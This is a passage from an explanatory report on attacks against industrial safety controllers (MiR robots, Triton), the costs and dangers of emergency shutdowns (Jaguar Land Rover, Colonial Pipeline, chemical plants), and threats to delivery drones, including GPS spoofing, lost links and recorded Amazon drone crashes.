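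The argument is weakest if the attacker can change the safety controller itself. This was possible on the MiR transport robots described earlier, which also had a fixed wireless password. The robots carry goods around factories and hospitals, and a programmable safety controller stops them when a laser scanner detects something too close. MiR's *PSA-007* (2021) acknowledges that robots shipped before June 2020 had a default password for this controller. The flaw, CVE-2020-10276, has a severity score of 9.8.

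An intruder on the robot's internal network could use the password to load an altered program onto the safety controller. According to NVD's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), the entry in the US government's database of flaws, this could keep the robot from stopping for an object in its way. The robot would still navigate normally, so the change would be "hard to detect before something happens". The wireless password made the attack easier because it could give someone nearby access to the internal network.

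MiR has used a different password for each robot since June 2020, and it tells owners of older robots to change theirs. An owner can also test the protective stop regularly by placing a dummy obstacle in the robot's path. This would reveal an altered program already running, although an attacker could alter the program just after a test.

The flaw shows that an intruder can sometimes reach a separate safety controller, but these are wheeled robots, so it doesn't show that anyone could do the same to a particular factory arm. The ABB safety board offered better protection in this respect because users couldn't reprogram it at all. If a safety controller is programmable, the factory should find out who can change its program, from which computers, and whether someone must first turn a key or press a button on the machine.

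### Triton

The best-documented attack on safety controllers happened at the Saudi plant in 2017, using malicious software usually known as Triton or Trisis. No robots were involved, but the plant's safety instrumented system did a similar job to a robot's safety controller on a larger scale, shutting down processes when they became dangerous. The plant used Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, a US government analysis of the software, explains that safety controllers often have several main processors and monitor themselves for faults.

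The intruders began in the company's office network. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) describes the investigation by FireEye Mandiant, the security company the plant hired. The intruders spent almost a year in the plant's networks before reaching the engineering workstation from which staff programmed the safety controllers. They stole little information and concentrated on getting closer to the controllers. They often worked outside normal hours, when fewer people were available to respond to an alarm.

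The plant's design should have kept the intruders out, but the boundary between its office and control networks was badly configured, according to Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who helped to investigate (Dark Reading, *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, 2019). The controllers also had a physical key that had to be in the "program" position before anyone could load new code. The key protects a controller only if staff turn it back and remove it after each change, and Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that some controllers were already in program mode when the intruders found them.

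In June 2017 the intruders loaded an early version of Triton onto one of these controllers. The safety system detected a problem and shut the plant down within minutes. In August they tried again with a version adapted to the plant's controllers. It copied itself to other controllers over several hours before the safety system shut the plant down again. This time the program code in a controller's redundant processors had failed a comparison check, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. A controller goes to its safe state when this check fails, because it might no longer respond correctly to danger.

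The shutdowns were probably an accident. FireEye concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attackers had stopped the plant by mistake while developing a way to cause physical damage. US prosecutors agree about the purpose. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that Triton would have let the safety system operate unsafely while it appeared normal. Prosecutors charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry, but no court has tested the allegations.

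If the attackers had succeeded, the controllers might not have stopped a later accident or a second attack on the process itself. The controllers protected equipment such as burners, and Gutmanis said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide. SecurityWeek notes that mechanical safety devices limit the damage someone can do through a safety controller, so the plant might still have had some protection. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens under pressure whatever the software does.

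Accounts of the August attack differ. Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* reports the company's early statement that two controllers had gone to their safe state, but Gutmanis later said the attack affected six. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* dates the attack to 4 August, and Dark Reading to 7 August. The disagreement about the June shutdown is more important.

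### How the first shutdown was misread

The June shutdown happened on a Saturday evening, when few staff were at the plant. According to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), Gutmanis said the investigation covered the mechanics and engineering of the safety system but not its cybersecurity. The investigators attributed the shutdown to a malfunction, and the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. Gutmanis called this a missed opportunity to prevent the August shutdown. Each shutdown lasted about a week.

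Gutmanis blames Schneider Electric for much of this. He says the company collected logs and diagnostic data, examined the equipment and attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure. Schneider Electric disputes this in a statement to Dark Reading. It says it wasn't at the plant in June and that the plant's own staff removed the main processors and sent them to its laboratory in California. Disconnecting the processors from power had erased their memory, so the laboratory could no longer tell whether there had been an attack. It tested whether the controllers worked correctly, found no fault and sent them back.

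The public record doesn't show who was responsible. Gutmanis joined the investigation only after the August shutdown, and Schneider Electric has a commercial interest in defending its conduct. But neither account mentions a search for intruders in June. If the controllers had no fault, as Schneider Electric says, the plant still had no explanation for why they had shut it down. That should have been a reason to look for another cause before relying on them again.

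The erased memory also shows that an ordinary repair can destroy evidence. When a safety controller stops a machine for no obvious reason, staff should copy the controller's program, memory and logs before disconnecting it, as long as the machine is in a safe state and waiting puts nobody at risk. They should also check the workstation used to program the controller. In August, Gutmanis found attack tools that the intruders had carelessly left on the engineering workstation.

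According to the indictment, Gladkikh returned to the company's network several weeks after the second shutdown and searched a file server for information on how the refinery had responded. A factory should therefore keep its plans and records for responding to an attack where an intruder in its network can't read them. Miller and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had found the group behind the attack at a second, unnamed industrial site.

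## What it costs to stop a production line or a plant

Stopping a factory robot rarely endangers anyone as directly as stopping a surgical robot does. The main harm is usually financial, and its size depends on how long the stop lasts and how much of the factory stops with the robot. In plants that process fuel or chemicals continuously, accidents are also more likely during shutdown and startup.

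### One robot, a line or a whole site

The table shows what a company typically loses at each scale.

| Loss | One robot | A line | A whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Often none if the stop is short | Everything the line would have made | Everything, sometimes at other sites too |
| Work in progress | The part the robot was working on | Parts halfway through gluing, painting or heating | The same on every line, plus stored material that spoils |
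| Tools | A cutter or welding tip stuck in a part | The same at several stations | Furnaces or pipes in which material has set |
| Restart labour | A technician for minutes or hours | A crew to clear and check each station | Specialists for weeks, including work on computers |
| Contract penalties | Unlikely | Possible if a delivery is late | Likely once stocks of finished goods run out |
| Suppliers' income | Unaffected | Payments delayed by hours or days | No orders for as long as the stop lasts |

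As the attack on Stryker showed, a cyberattack can stop a whole site without reaching any robots, because production also depends on the computers that handle orders, parts and shipping.

### How buffers delay the loss

A buffer is a stock of half-finished parts between two stations. When a robot stops, the stations after it keep working until they use up the buffer, and those before it keep working until they have nowhere to put their parts. A short stop may therefore not reduce output.

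In this invented example, a robot welds car bodies and passes them to the rest of the line. Assume that:

- the line completes 30 cars an hour;
- the buffer after the robot holds 20 bodies, enough for 40 minutes;
- the factory can't make up lost cars later;
- each lost car costs £21,600.

The last figure comes from an actual stoppage at Jaguar Land Rover. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that estimates the economic damage from cyberattacks, calculated that the company lost £108 million a week while it was building about 5,000 fewer cars a week. That sum covers lost profit and fixed costs, such as rent, that continue while a line is stopped.

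For any stop longer than 40 minutes, the loss is:

Cars lost = 30 × (hours stopped − 2/3)

| Length of stop | Cars lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0 | £0 |
| 1 hour | 10 | £216,000 |
| 2 hours | 40 | £864,000 |
| 8 hours | 220 | £4.8 million |

Doubling the stop from one hour to two quadruples the loss, because the buffer covers most of the first hour and none of the second. Doubling a longer stop comes closer to doubling the loss, because each further hour loses the same 30 cars. In a real factory, other costs can then make the loss grow faster again. Late deliveries may trigger penalties, and a supplier that has run out of money can't deliver parts when the line restarts. But a factory that can build the missing cars on overtime loses less than the table shows.

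The buffer also takes time to refill. If the robot can weld 33 bodies an hour and the line takes 30, the buffer gains only 3 an hour and needs almost seven hours to fill up. If a second one-hour stop came two hours after the first, the buffer would hold only 6 bodies, and the plant would lose production of 24 cars instead of 10.

### Frequent false stops and bypassed safety devices

Short stops can therefore be expensive if there are enough of them. Suppose a badly adjusted light curtain stops the same robot 20 times in an eight-hour shift, for five minutes each time. The buffer could easily cover any one of these stops, but together they leave the robot only 380 minutes to work. It can weld 209 bodies in that time, and the line needs 240. Once the buffer is empty, the factory loses 31 cars a shift to spurious stops.

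Workers under pressure to meet a target then have a strong reason to bypass the light curtain, because doing so restarts the line at once and on most days nobody gets hurt. After many false stops, they may also assume that the next one is false. The bypass also removes protection against real dangers, and an attacker who could trigger false stops might provoke staff into bypassing the curtain.

It is hard to say how often people bypass safety measures. DGUV's accident figures for robots include cases with deliberately bypassed guards, but they leave out bypasses that injured nobody. Some specialists told Quarta and colleagues that the standard safety measures were too limiting, which is a motive for bypassing them but doesn't show that anyone did. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) warns plants not to bypass critical safety devices while troubleshooting during startup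 or shutdown, but it doesn't give a rate either.

A factory can collect better evidence about itself by inspecting its guards without notice and by looking for devices that used to stop the robot several times a week and suddenly no longer do. Fixing the cause of the false stops should work better than forbidding the bypass, because it removes the reason for bypassing.

### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

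Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, is the most expensive recent example of a whole company stopping. Much of what is known about the cyberattack on the company comes from *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack that caused $2.5 bn hit*, a New York Times investigation by Goldman, Bradley and colleagues that relies partly on unnamed sources. In June 2025 a hacker published information suggesting that someone was inside JLR's network. The company updated its software and rebuilt an ageing server that its factories relied on, but other intruders had already got in.

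On 31 August the attackers used ransomware, software that encrypts files so that the owner can't use them. They had designed it to lock both the main servers and the backups. JLR shut down its systems within hours, which halted factories in England, Slovakia, Brazil, China and India. On 2 September, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) described the shutdown as "proactively shutting down our systems" to limit the damage.

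The statement didn't list the systems, but the order of recovery gives some idea of which they were. By 25 September JLR had restored enough computing capacity to start clearing its overdue payments to suppliers, and its parts warehouse was returning to full operation. On 23 September JLR had extended the pause in factory production to 1 October, but limited production didn't resume until 8 October. Production stopped completely for about five weeks and returned to normal in mid-November, about eleven weeks after the stop.

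Manual work caused part of the delay. Palmer (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that JLR's security chief at the time wanted more than 30,000 employees to change their passwords, and enforced the resets in person. If each reset took ten minutes, they would take more than 5,000 hours of employees' time.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the loss to the UK at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. It used public accounts, sales figures and conversations with people in the industry, not JLR's internal records. For the standstill, it multiplied the weekly loss of £108 million by the number of weeks. It assumed production would then recover at a constant rate from 8 October to early January 2026, followed by three months at 120% of normal output to catch up. It used the same production assumptions for suppliers, and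 added the cost of rebuilding JLR's computers and the losses of dealers and others further down the chain. The total excludes factories and suppliers outside the UK.

The recovery was about seven weeks faster than the Centre had assumed. If it followed a straight line to mid-November, the Centre's weekly figure would make JLR's part of the loss £350 million to £400 million smaller, not counting any change in the catch-up period or the suppliers' losses. The £1.9 billion estimate may therefore be too high, although the Centre doesn't appear to have revised it. The weekly figure is also uncertain. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* cites analysts who put the loss at around £50 million a week, less than half the Centre's figure, though they may not have counted the same costs.

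JLR's accounts don't show how much the production stop alone cost. The company's direct costs from the cyber attack came to nearly £260 million, according to Evo's *Jaguar Land Rover losses continue post cyber attack*, but this leaves out the profit on cars it never sold. From October to December it made a pre-tax loss of £310 million, after a profit of £523 million a year earlier. The Independent's *JLR suffers further losses after lengthy cyber attack impact* attributes this to US tariffs, a weaker Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models, as well as the attack. Some of the harm outlasted the stop because new cars take time to reach dealers. City AM's *Jaguar Land Rover sales tumble after cyber attack disruption* reports that JLR's deliveries to dealers in that quarter fell by more than 40%, although the factories were working normally for half of it.

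JLR's nearly one thousand direct suppliers, and the thousands more further down the supply chain, had less money to fall back on. The Cyber Monitoring Centre found that some cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one owner took out a personally backed loan. JLR arranged £500 million of support for suppliers, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Centre's technical committee, called the guarantee an "unfortunate precedent" because the government had no clear criteria for it, according to TechRadar's *It would be better to have a framework*.

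The public account of who carried out the attack has also changed. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed it, but Goldman and colleagues reported in 2026 that investigators blame a Russian group, and that nobody yet knows whether the Russian state directed it. LBC's *MPs demand transparency over reports Russians hacked Jaguar Land Rover* notes that the British government declined to comment on the investigation. Whether the state directed the attack affects how to judge the shutdown, because criminals who want a ransom gain nothing from a stopped factory unless the victim pays, while a saboteur may only want to stop production.

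### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, also shut down as a precaution. According to its chief executive's account to Congress, *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network just before 5:00 on the morning of 7 May 2021. A control-room supervisor ordered a halt, which any employee may do if they think the system's safety is at risk. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

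Restarting took until the evening of 12 May. Staff searched the computers for malicious software, drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the line, and read instruments by hand because the control system couldn't show them the pipeline's condition. Drivers rushed to fill up, and gas stations ran out of fuel in 11 states and Washington, D.C. (WGBH, 2021). Panic buying, rather than missed deliveries, caused some of these shortages, so the cost of a stop can depend on how the public reacts.

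Colonial Pipeline ran some local lines manually within hours. It couldn't do this everywhere, partly because many of the older workers who knew how had been retiring, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. Executives decided that paying the ransom of more than $4 million would be a faster way to restart. A company that keeps practising manual operation has a fallback that an attack on its computers can't easily remove.

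### What the companies knew when they stopped

The Colonial supervisor knew that attackers were in the office network, but not how they had got in or how far they had gone. Blount testified that the halt was meant to keep the malicious software out of the pipeline's control network, "if it had not already" reached it. Executives most feared that hackers could take physical control of critical equipment, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). KTVZ's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends his handling of ransomware attack* reports that finding out how far the attackers had gone would have taken days, even with the company's backups.

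Blount told Congress that the response had stopped the software from spreading. That may be true of the response as a whole, because disconnecting the two networks blocks malicious software. Stopping the pumps doesn't block it, but does limit the physical damage if the attackers have already crossed from one network to the other. A company that can quickly separate its networks and check that the separation worked may be able to do so without stopping its pumps. When senators asked about the decision, Blount declined to speculate about what would have happened otherwise, according to Pub K Group's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends shutdown and ransom payment in congressional hearing*.

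JLR had better evidence of immediate danger, because the ransomware was already attacking its servers. Goldman and colleagues report that the shutdown kept the attackers from taking complete control of the global network. It is less clear whether the attackers threatened the factory equipment. The Cyber Monitoring Centre takes the decision to stop as a sign that JLR saw a significant risk to that equipment, but thinks serious damage to it is unlikely because production restarted in October.

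The total loss in each case does not measure the cost of the decision to stop. If JLR had kept running, the ransomware would probably have halted much of its production anyway, and without backups the recovery could have taken longer. Five more weeks at the Centre's weekly figure would have cost JLR another £540 million in the UK alone, though outsiders cannot check how likely such a delay was. Both decisions look reasonable given what staff knew at the time, and a stopping rule can use only that information. Colonial's preparation was weaker than its decision, since it had no dedicated plan for ransomware.

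### The dangers of shutting down and restarting

A car line can safely stand idle for weeks, but a refinery or chemical plant is harder to leave idle and to restart because it still holds heat, pressure and reactive material. According to a CSB safety bulletin (2005), startup means establishing stable flows, levels, temperatures and pressures in large equipment while staff run many of the automatic systems by hand. Valves may be in the wrong position, and in plants that seldom stop, few operators have practised the steps. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) adds that staff may be tired and under pressure to resume production. A cyberattack is likely to increase both the fatigue and the pressure.

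Two accidents in the CSB's digest show the dangers of shutting down and restarting a plant. In 2002 a distillation column in Mississippi exploded five weeks after operators had shut it down. They thought they had isolated it, but steam leaking through valves kept heating 1,200 gallons of chemical left inside. Three workers were injured. In 2008 a pesticide unit in West Virginia exploded during a restart after the company had installed a new control system, and two workers died. Staff hadn't tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and the operators had too little training on the new system. A plant that replaces its control computers after an attack could easily make the same mistakes.

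Statistics on these dangers are weaker than their frequent repetition suggests. The CSB's digest states that process accidents happen five times as often during startup as in normal operation. That figure comes from a 1995 guideline by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which cites a 1992 collection of large property losses. The digest also attributes half of refinery accidents to startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Its source is *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing article in which two ExxonMobil engineers write that plants spend less than 10% of their time in transient operations but have more than 50% of their accidents then. If so, accidents are at least nine times as frequent per hour of transient operation as per hour of normal running.

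However, the engineers rely on analyses from 1998 and define "transient" very broadly, including emergencies, equipment running outside its design limits and even leaks of hazardous material. Many accidents begin with one of these, so some count as transient only because something had already gone wrong. A conference abstract, *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (2013), gives a share of about 65% without naming a source.

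The CSB's own investigations give a much lower share. Of 38 major accidents it investigated between 1998 and 2005, three (8%) happened during the startup of a continuous process. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170, according to EHS Today's *CSB Urges Oil and Chemical Facilities to Take Special Safety Precautions*. The 8% excludes shutdowns and the startup of batch processes. Startup could still be unusually dangerous, since a plant that runs for years between stops may spend far less than 8% of its time starting up. But the CSB investigates only some accidents, and nobody recorded how many startups went well. The figures support treating a restart as dangerous, but they can't show how much risk one more emergency stop adds at a particular plant, and they provide almost no evidence about robot lines.

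Much of the danger seems avoidable. *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations* (2020) concludes that better maintenance or a proper readiness review before the restart could have reduced the risk in many cases. AIChE's *Be Smart Safe Restart* (2020) lists what such a review might look for after a long stop, including corrosion, stuck instruments and disabled alarms.

Operators can sometimes avoid a full shutdown by putting equipment into temporary standby. For example, CCPS's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode* describes keeping warm material circulating while operators look for the fault. People still need to watch the temperature and pressure during standby, which is the state the operators in Mississippi believed their column was in.

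## Delivery drones: attacks, in-flight emergencies and grounded fleets

A drone that develops a fault in flight has to come down when its battery runs low, often over bystanders, whereas a refinery can sometimes stay in standby while operators look for the fault. An attacker can cause such an in-flight emergency from a distance by interfering with the signals the drone depends on. The best-known delivery drone accidents so far involved cables and cranes, and nobody reported them as attacks.

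### What a delivery drone depends on

Amazon's MK30 flies itself to customers up to about seven and a half miles from its base while a pilot monitors it, according to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*. It hovers over the customer's yard, drops the package from about 13 feet, then climbs straight up and follows its route back, as Richman writes in *Amazon Drone Delivers Shampoo, Then Crashes Onto a Neighbor’s Garage in Michigan*.

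Delivery drones typically need satellites to find their position, their own sensors to avoid obstacles, and a command link to stay in contact with the operator. A traffic service may keep them away from other drones, and fleet software assigns routes and distributes updates. An attacker could block or falsify the data from any of these.

| What the drone depends on | If an attacker blocks it | If an attacker falsifies it or takes it over | Cross-check |
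|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | The drone has to navigate by its own sensors, or drifts | It leaves its route while reporting that it is on it | Cameras, motion sensors and air pressure |
| Its own sensors | It may not detect a wire, a tree or the ground | It avoids an obstacle that isn't there, or misses a real one | Other types of sensor, and a map |
| Command link | The operator can't intervene | Someone else gives the commands | Proof of who sent each command, and the approved flight plan |
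| Traffic service | It gets no warning of other drones | It moves out of the way of an imaginary aircraft, perhaps towards a real one | Its own sensors, and direct broadcasts from nearby aircraft |
| Fleet software | It gets no new routes, and the whole fleet may have to stop | Every drone gets a wrong route or altered software | Signed software, and a separate record of approved routes |

Locke Lord's *Drones Aren't Just Hackers' Targets* (2020) summarises a review by the research organisation RAND, in which denial of service and spoofing were the most common attacks on drones in flight. The review is old, and it counts types of attack, not how often they happen to delivery drones.

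*Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks on a drone's communications from attacks that change how the drone itself behaves, and puts satellite spoofing in the second group. The command link can keep working perfectly during a spoofing attack. But the operator's map shows the position the drone reports, so it may show a normal flight while the drone is somewhere else.

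### Jamming and spoofing satellite signals

Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing).

In a June 2012 test at White Sands, New Mexico, a team led by Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the GPS of a small unmanned helicopter as it hovered. From roughly 600 metres away, the team sent false signals that made the helicopter's navigation system calculate that it was rising. The helicopter descended to compensate, and a safety pilot had to take over to keep it from hitting the ground. The team did all this without altering the helicopter's software. The test is weaker evidence about today's delivery drones, which may carry more sensors that could contradict a false signal.

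The best recent measurements of GPS interference come from airliners. The European aviation regulator EASA and the airline association IATA reported in 2025 that GPS signal losses rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, a network of flight crews and dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. Much of this interference comes from conflict zones, and it reaches airliners from far away because nothing blocks the signal. Buildings and hills shield a drone near the ground from distant transmitters, but not from one in the next street. Spoofing has therefore become routine in some regions, but the airliner figures can't be used to estimate the risk to a parcel drone in a suburb.

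A drone can check its satellite position against its motion sensors, which measure acceleration. The flight computer adds up the accelerations to estimate how far the drone has moved. A small constant error in the measurement grows quickly:

Position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the motion sensors' position estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. Motion sensors can therefore reveal a sudden jump in the position reported by satellite navigation, but they can't guide the drone home on their own. An attacker might shift the reported position so slowly that the difference looks like ordinary sensor error.

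A camera pointed at the ground makes a slow shift in the drone's satellite-derived position easier to detect. If the camera shows that the drone is stationary while the satellite-derived position moves at half a metre per second, the two differ by 10 metres after 20 seconds. The camera is less useful in the dark or over water or snow. A receiver with several antennas can also check which directions the signals come from, because real satellites are spread across the sky while a single spoofer transmits from one place.

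Authenticated satellite signals are harder to fake. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered them free since July 2025 through a service called OSNMA. A satellite adds a short code to its navigation data and later sends the key needed to check it. The receiver can verify that the key belongs to a series it already trusts. A spoofer doesn't have the key in advance, so it can't produce valid codes for false data.

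The service protects the data, but a receiver calculates its position from when the signals arrive. An attacker who records real signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay may still be able to make the receiver calculate the wrong position. Authentication doesn't stop jamming either. Ordinary civil GPS signals don't carry these authentication codes, so a drone that uses both systems is better protected only if its software uses the right one when they disagree.

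### The command link, the traffic service and the fleet software

Hills, buildings and crowded radio frequencies can interrupt a drone's link, so a lost link doesn't necessarily mean an attack. A drone can usually fly safely without the link for a while. As in telesurgery, encryption and authentication can keep outsiders from giving commands, but not from blocking the link. A second link on another frequency makes jamming harder.

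An attacker who knows how a drone responds to a lost link may only need to jam it. If the drone always lands at once, a thief can choose where to jam it and wait underneath. The operator should therefore treat repeated lost links at the same place as suspicious, even if each one looks like ordinary interference.

Yu and colleagues describe attacks that delete, alter or invent the messages that coordinate a group of drones, and warn that these could lead to mid-air collisions. A drone can check data from its traffic service against broadcasts from nearby aircraft. Conventional aircraft often broadcast their identity, position and speed once a second using a system called ADS-B, but not all of them have it, and the FAA bars drones from broadcasting this way because the frequency is too crowded. Radar and cameras can also detect aircraft, but an expert quoted in AVweb's *Part 108’s Implications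 for Drone and GA Safety* says that their range is short and that weather and light affect them. A drone that can't trust its traffic service on a foggy night may have no good way to detect other aircraft, which strengthens the case for landing soon.

An intruder in the fleet software could affect the most drones, especially if the drones share credentials. Signed updates help drones reject altered software, but not a wrong route sent by the fleet software itself, because that message is authentic. To guard against wrong routes, each drone needs its own limits, such as a stored map of areas it must never enter, which the fleet software can't change during flight.

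### Choosing what to do in the air

A drone in trouble has up to seven choices.

| Choice | When it is the least harmful | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The link is lost, but the position is reliable and the rest of the route is safer than turning back | An undetected intruder keeps control for longer |
| Hover | The interruption will probably be short and the battery is well charged | It uses up the battery, and the drone drifts if its position is wrong |
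| Return | The link stays lost and the way back is clear | The drone depends on its position for the whole flight home |
| Divert | It can't reach its base, but it can reach a prepared landing place | Other drones may be heading for the same place |
| Land now | The drone is damaged or its position is doubtful, and the ground below is clear | People, traffic, cables or a waiting thief |
| Release a parachute | The drone can't fly under control and is high enough for the parachute to open | It drifts with the wind and nobody can steer it |
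| Cut the motors | It is on the ground or tangled close to it, or flying on would be worse than a fall | It falls without control |

After a lost link, a healthy drone can usually try the first four rows in order. For example, it might hover for 20 seconds in case the link comes back, then return to base, and divert if the battery won't last. It doesn't need to release a parachute, because it is still flying under control. A drone that treated every lost link as a takeover would drop onto people because of ordinary radio interference.

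A suspected takeover is different because some responses depend on what the attacker has changed. If the satellite position is false, returning to base could take the drone anywhere, so landing using cameras is safer. If the attacker is sending commands over the link, the drone can ignore all new commands, including the operator's, and finish the plan it stored before takeoff.

If the attacker controls the flight computer, the first five choices may all be unavailable, because they need working flight software. That leaves a parachute or a motor switch with its own electronics and its own way of receiving a command. Cutting the motors over a street can kill someone. Cutting them in the air is the least harmful choice only when the drone is about to do something worse, such as fly into a crowd or a passenger aircraft, or when it is over ground known to be empty.

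### How hard a falling drone hits

The MK30 weighs just under 80 pounds, or about 36 kilograms, without a package. Its energy when it hits the ground depends on its mass and speed:

Energy = ½ × mass × speed²

Without air resistance, the speed after a fall is:

Speed = √(2 × 9.81 × height)

The table starts at about 4 metres, the height from which the MK30 drops its packages. It also uses 400 feet (122 metres), which WXYZ gives as the top of the low-altitude airspace for drones. A tumbling drone meets a lot of air resistance, so the third row caps its speed at 30 metres per second. The last row is for a drone descending by parachute at 5 metres per second. Both speeds are assumptions, not measurements of the MK30.

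| Descent | Speed on impact | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from 4 metres | 8.9 m/s | 1,400 joules |
| Fall from 122 metres, no air resistance | 48.9 m/s | 43,000 joules |
| Fall from 122 metres, with air resistance | 30 m/s | 16,200 joules |
| Descent under a parachute | 5 m/s | 450 joules |

The parachute cuts the drone's impact speed to a sixth and its impact energy to a thirty-sixth, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. The drone then hits about as hard as if dropped from 1.3 metres.

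A parachute greatly reduces the harm a heavy drone can do, but an impact of 450 joules could still badly injure a person. It is about 13 times the upper reference for injury in existing US rules for small drones that fly over people, which is 25 foot-pounds, or about 34 joules. The comparison is rough because those rules don't cover an aircraft as heavy as the MK30, and a drone doesn't transfer all its energy to the person it hits.

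A drone descending by parachute also drifts with the wind. From 100 metres, a descent at 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds, and a wind of 8 metres per second would carry the drone 160 metres in that time. It could land on a road the operator had planned to avoid. A parachute may also not have time to open when the drone is near the ground, as it is when making a delivery.

### The accident record

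On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone in Waco, Texas, had just dropped off a package when one of its propellers hit an overhead internet cable. HNGN's *Amazon Delivery Drone Activates Safety Feature After Hitting Overhead Cable* (2025) describes a video in which the drone becomes tangled, its motor shuts off and it glides down. It landed with one damaged propeller, and nobody was hurt. Amazon said the safety system had worked as designed and called the descent a "safe contingent landing".

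A year later, on 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered shampoo to a house in Huntington Woods, Michigan. As it climbed away, it hit a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. The customer, Jim Brennan, said it moved "like a sick bird" and couldn't get away. It crashed onto a neighbour's garage and damaged the roof. According to the FAA's preliminary report, it also became entangled in power lines. Again nobody was hurt, but the neighbour said that on a summer evening his family could have been in the yard.

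Both flights began to go wrong in almost the same way, with a cable strike. The drone in Waco then shut off its motor and came down, while the one in Michigan seems to have stayed under power. Two accidents are too few to establish that stopping early is better after a cable strike, though they might suggest it. The Michigan drone also lost a whole propeller, and the other accounts come from a video and a witness. A parachute probably would not have helped either drone, because both were so low.

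Richman reports that an Amazon crew reached the garage within 10 minutes but needed utility workers to help get the drone down. They finished at around 7:30 p.m., about three hours after the crash. Amazon removed the battery, which was hot, according to Entre Líneas' *Un dron de Amazon realiza una entrega y termina estrellado* (2026). A drone can therefore remain dangerous after it crashes, and the crew dealing with it isn't available for another one.

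Other accidents have had effects beyond the drones themselves. In October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones struck the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and Amazon temporarily stopped deliveries in the area. Swiss Re's *New risks from drone technology* cites 2022 press reports of a food-delivery drone that landed on power lines and cut off electricity to thousands of people, and of an Amazon drone crash in Oregon that started a fire covering several acres. Amazon also had software-related test crashes in December 2024.

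Entre Líneas counts about a dozen reported Amazon drone accidents in the United States since 2021. Amazon says its drones have made hundreds of thousands of deliveries in 2026 alone. If that means at least 200,000, a dozen accidents would be fewer than one per 16,000 deliveries, even if they had all happened in 2026. The real rate is uncertain because the FAA requires operators to report accidents only if they cause serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other people's property, so the count can miss smaller ones. WXYZ also quotes unnamed sources who say the Michigan crash wasn't the service's first emergency in the state, which Amazon hasn't confirmed.

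A low accident rate can still mean many accidents if the fleet grows. Amazon plans to deliver up to 500 million packages a year by drone by the end of the decade, according to HNGN. At one accident per million deliveries, that would be up to 500 accidents a year.

None of the reports describes any of these accidents as an attack. The FAA's preliminary notice on the Michigan crash doesn't explain why the drone hit the cable, but the drone may simply have failed to detect it. Thin cables are hard to detect, and both drones ran into one while climbing out of a yard. Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link coordinates drone traffic, told WXYZ that some places aren't mapped well enough and suggested better detection on the drone itself. A forged map or a disabled sensor could cause the same crash, so investigators should preserve the drone's logs before they repair it.

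Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) says the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, are both looking into the crash. The NTSB had earlier said only that it was gathering information and hadn't decided whether to open an investigation.

### When a whole fleet has to land

An operator who suspects an intruder in the fleet software may want to ground every drone. Keeping landed drones on the ground is easy, but it is harder to decide what to do with those already in the air.

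Mint reports that Amazon's drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. If the flights are spread evenly over 12 hours and each lasts 15 minutes, about 125 drones are in the air at any moment. Amazon has many bases, so the drones would not all be over one city, but a command to land immediately would still put about 125 of them down in yards, streets and car parks within minutes. Some would land near people or get stuck on roofs, and crews could not reach them all at once. If the drones all returned to their bases instead, they would have to share landing places, and some might run out of battery while waiting.

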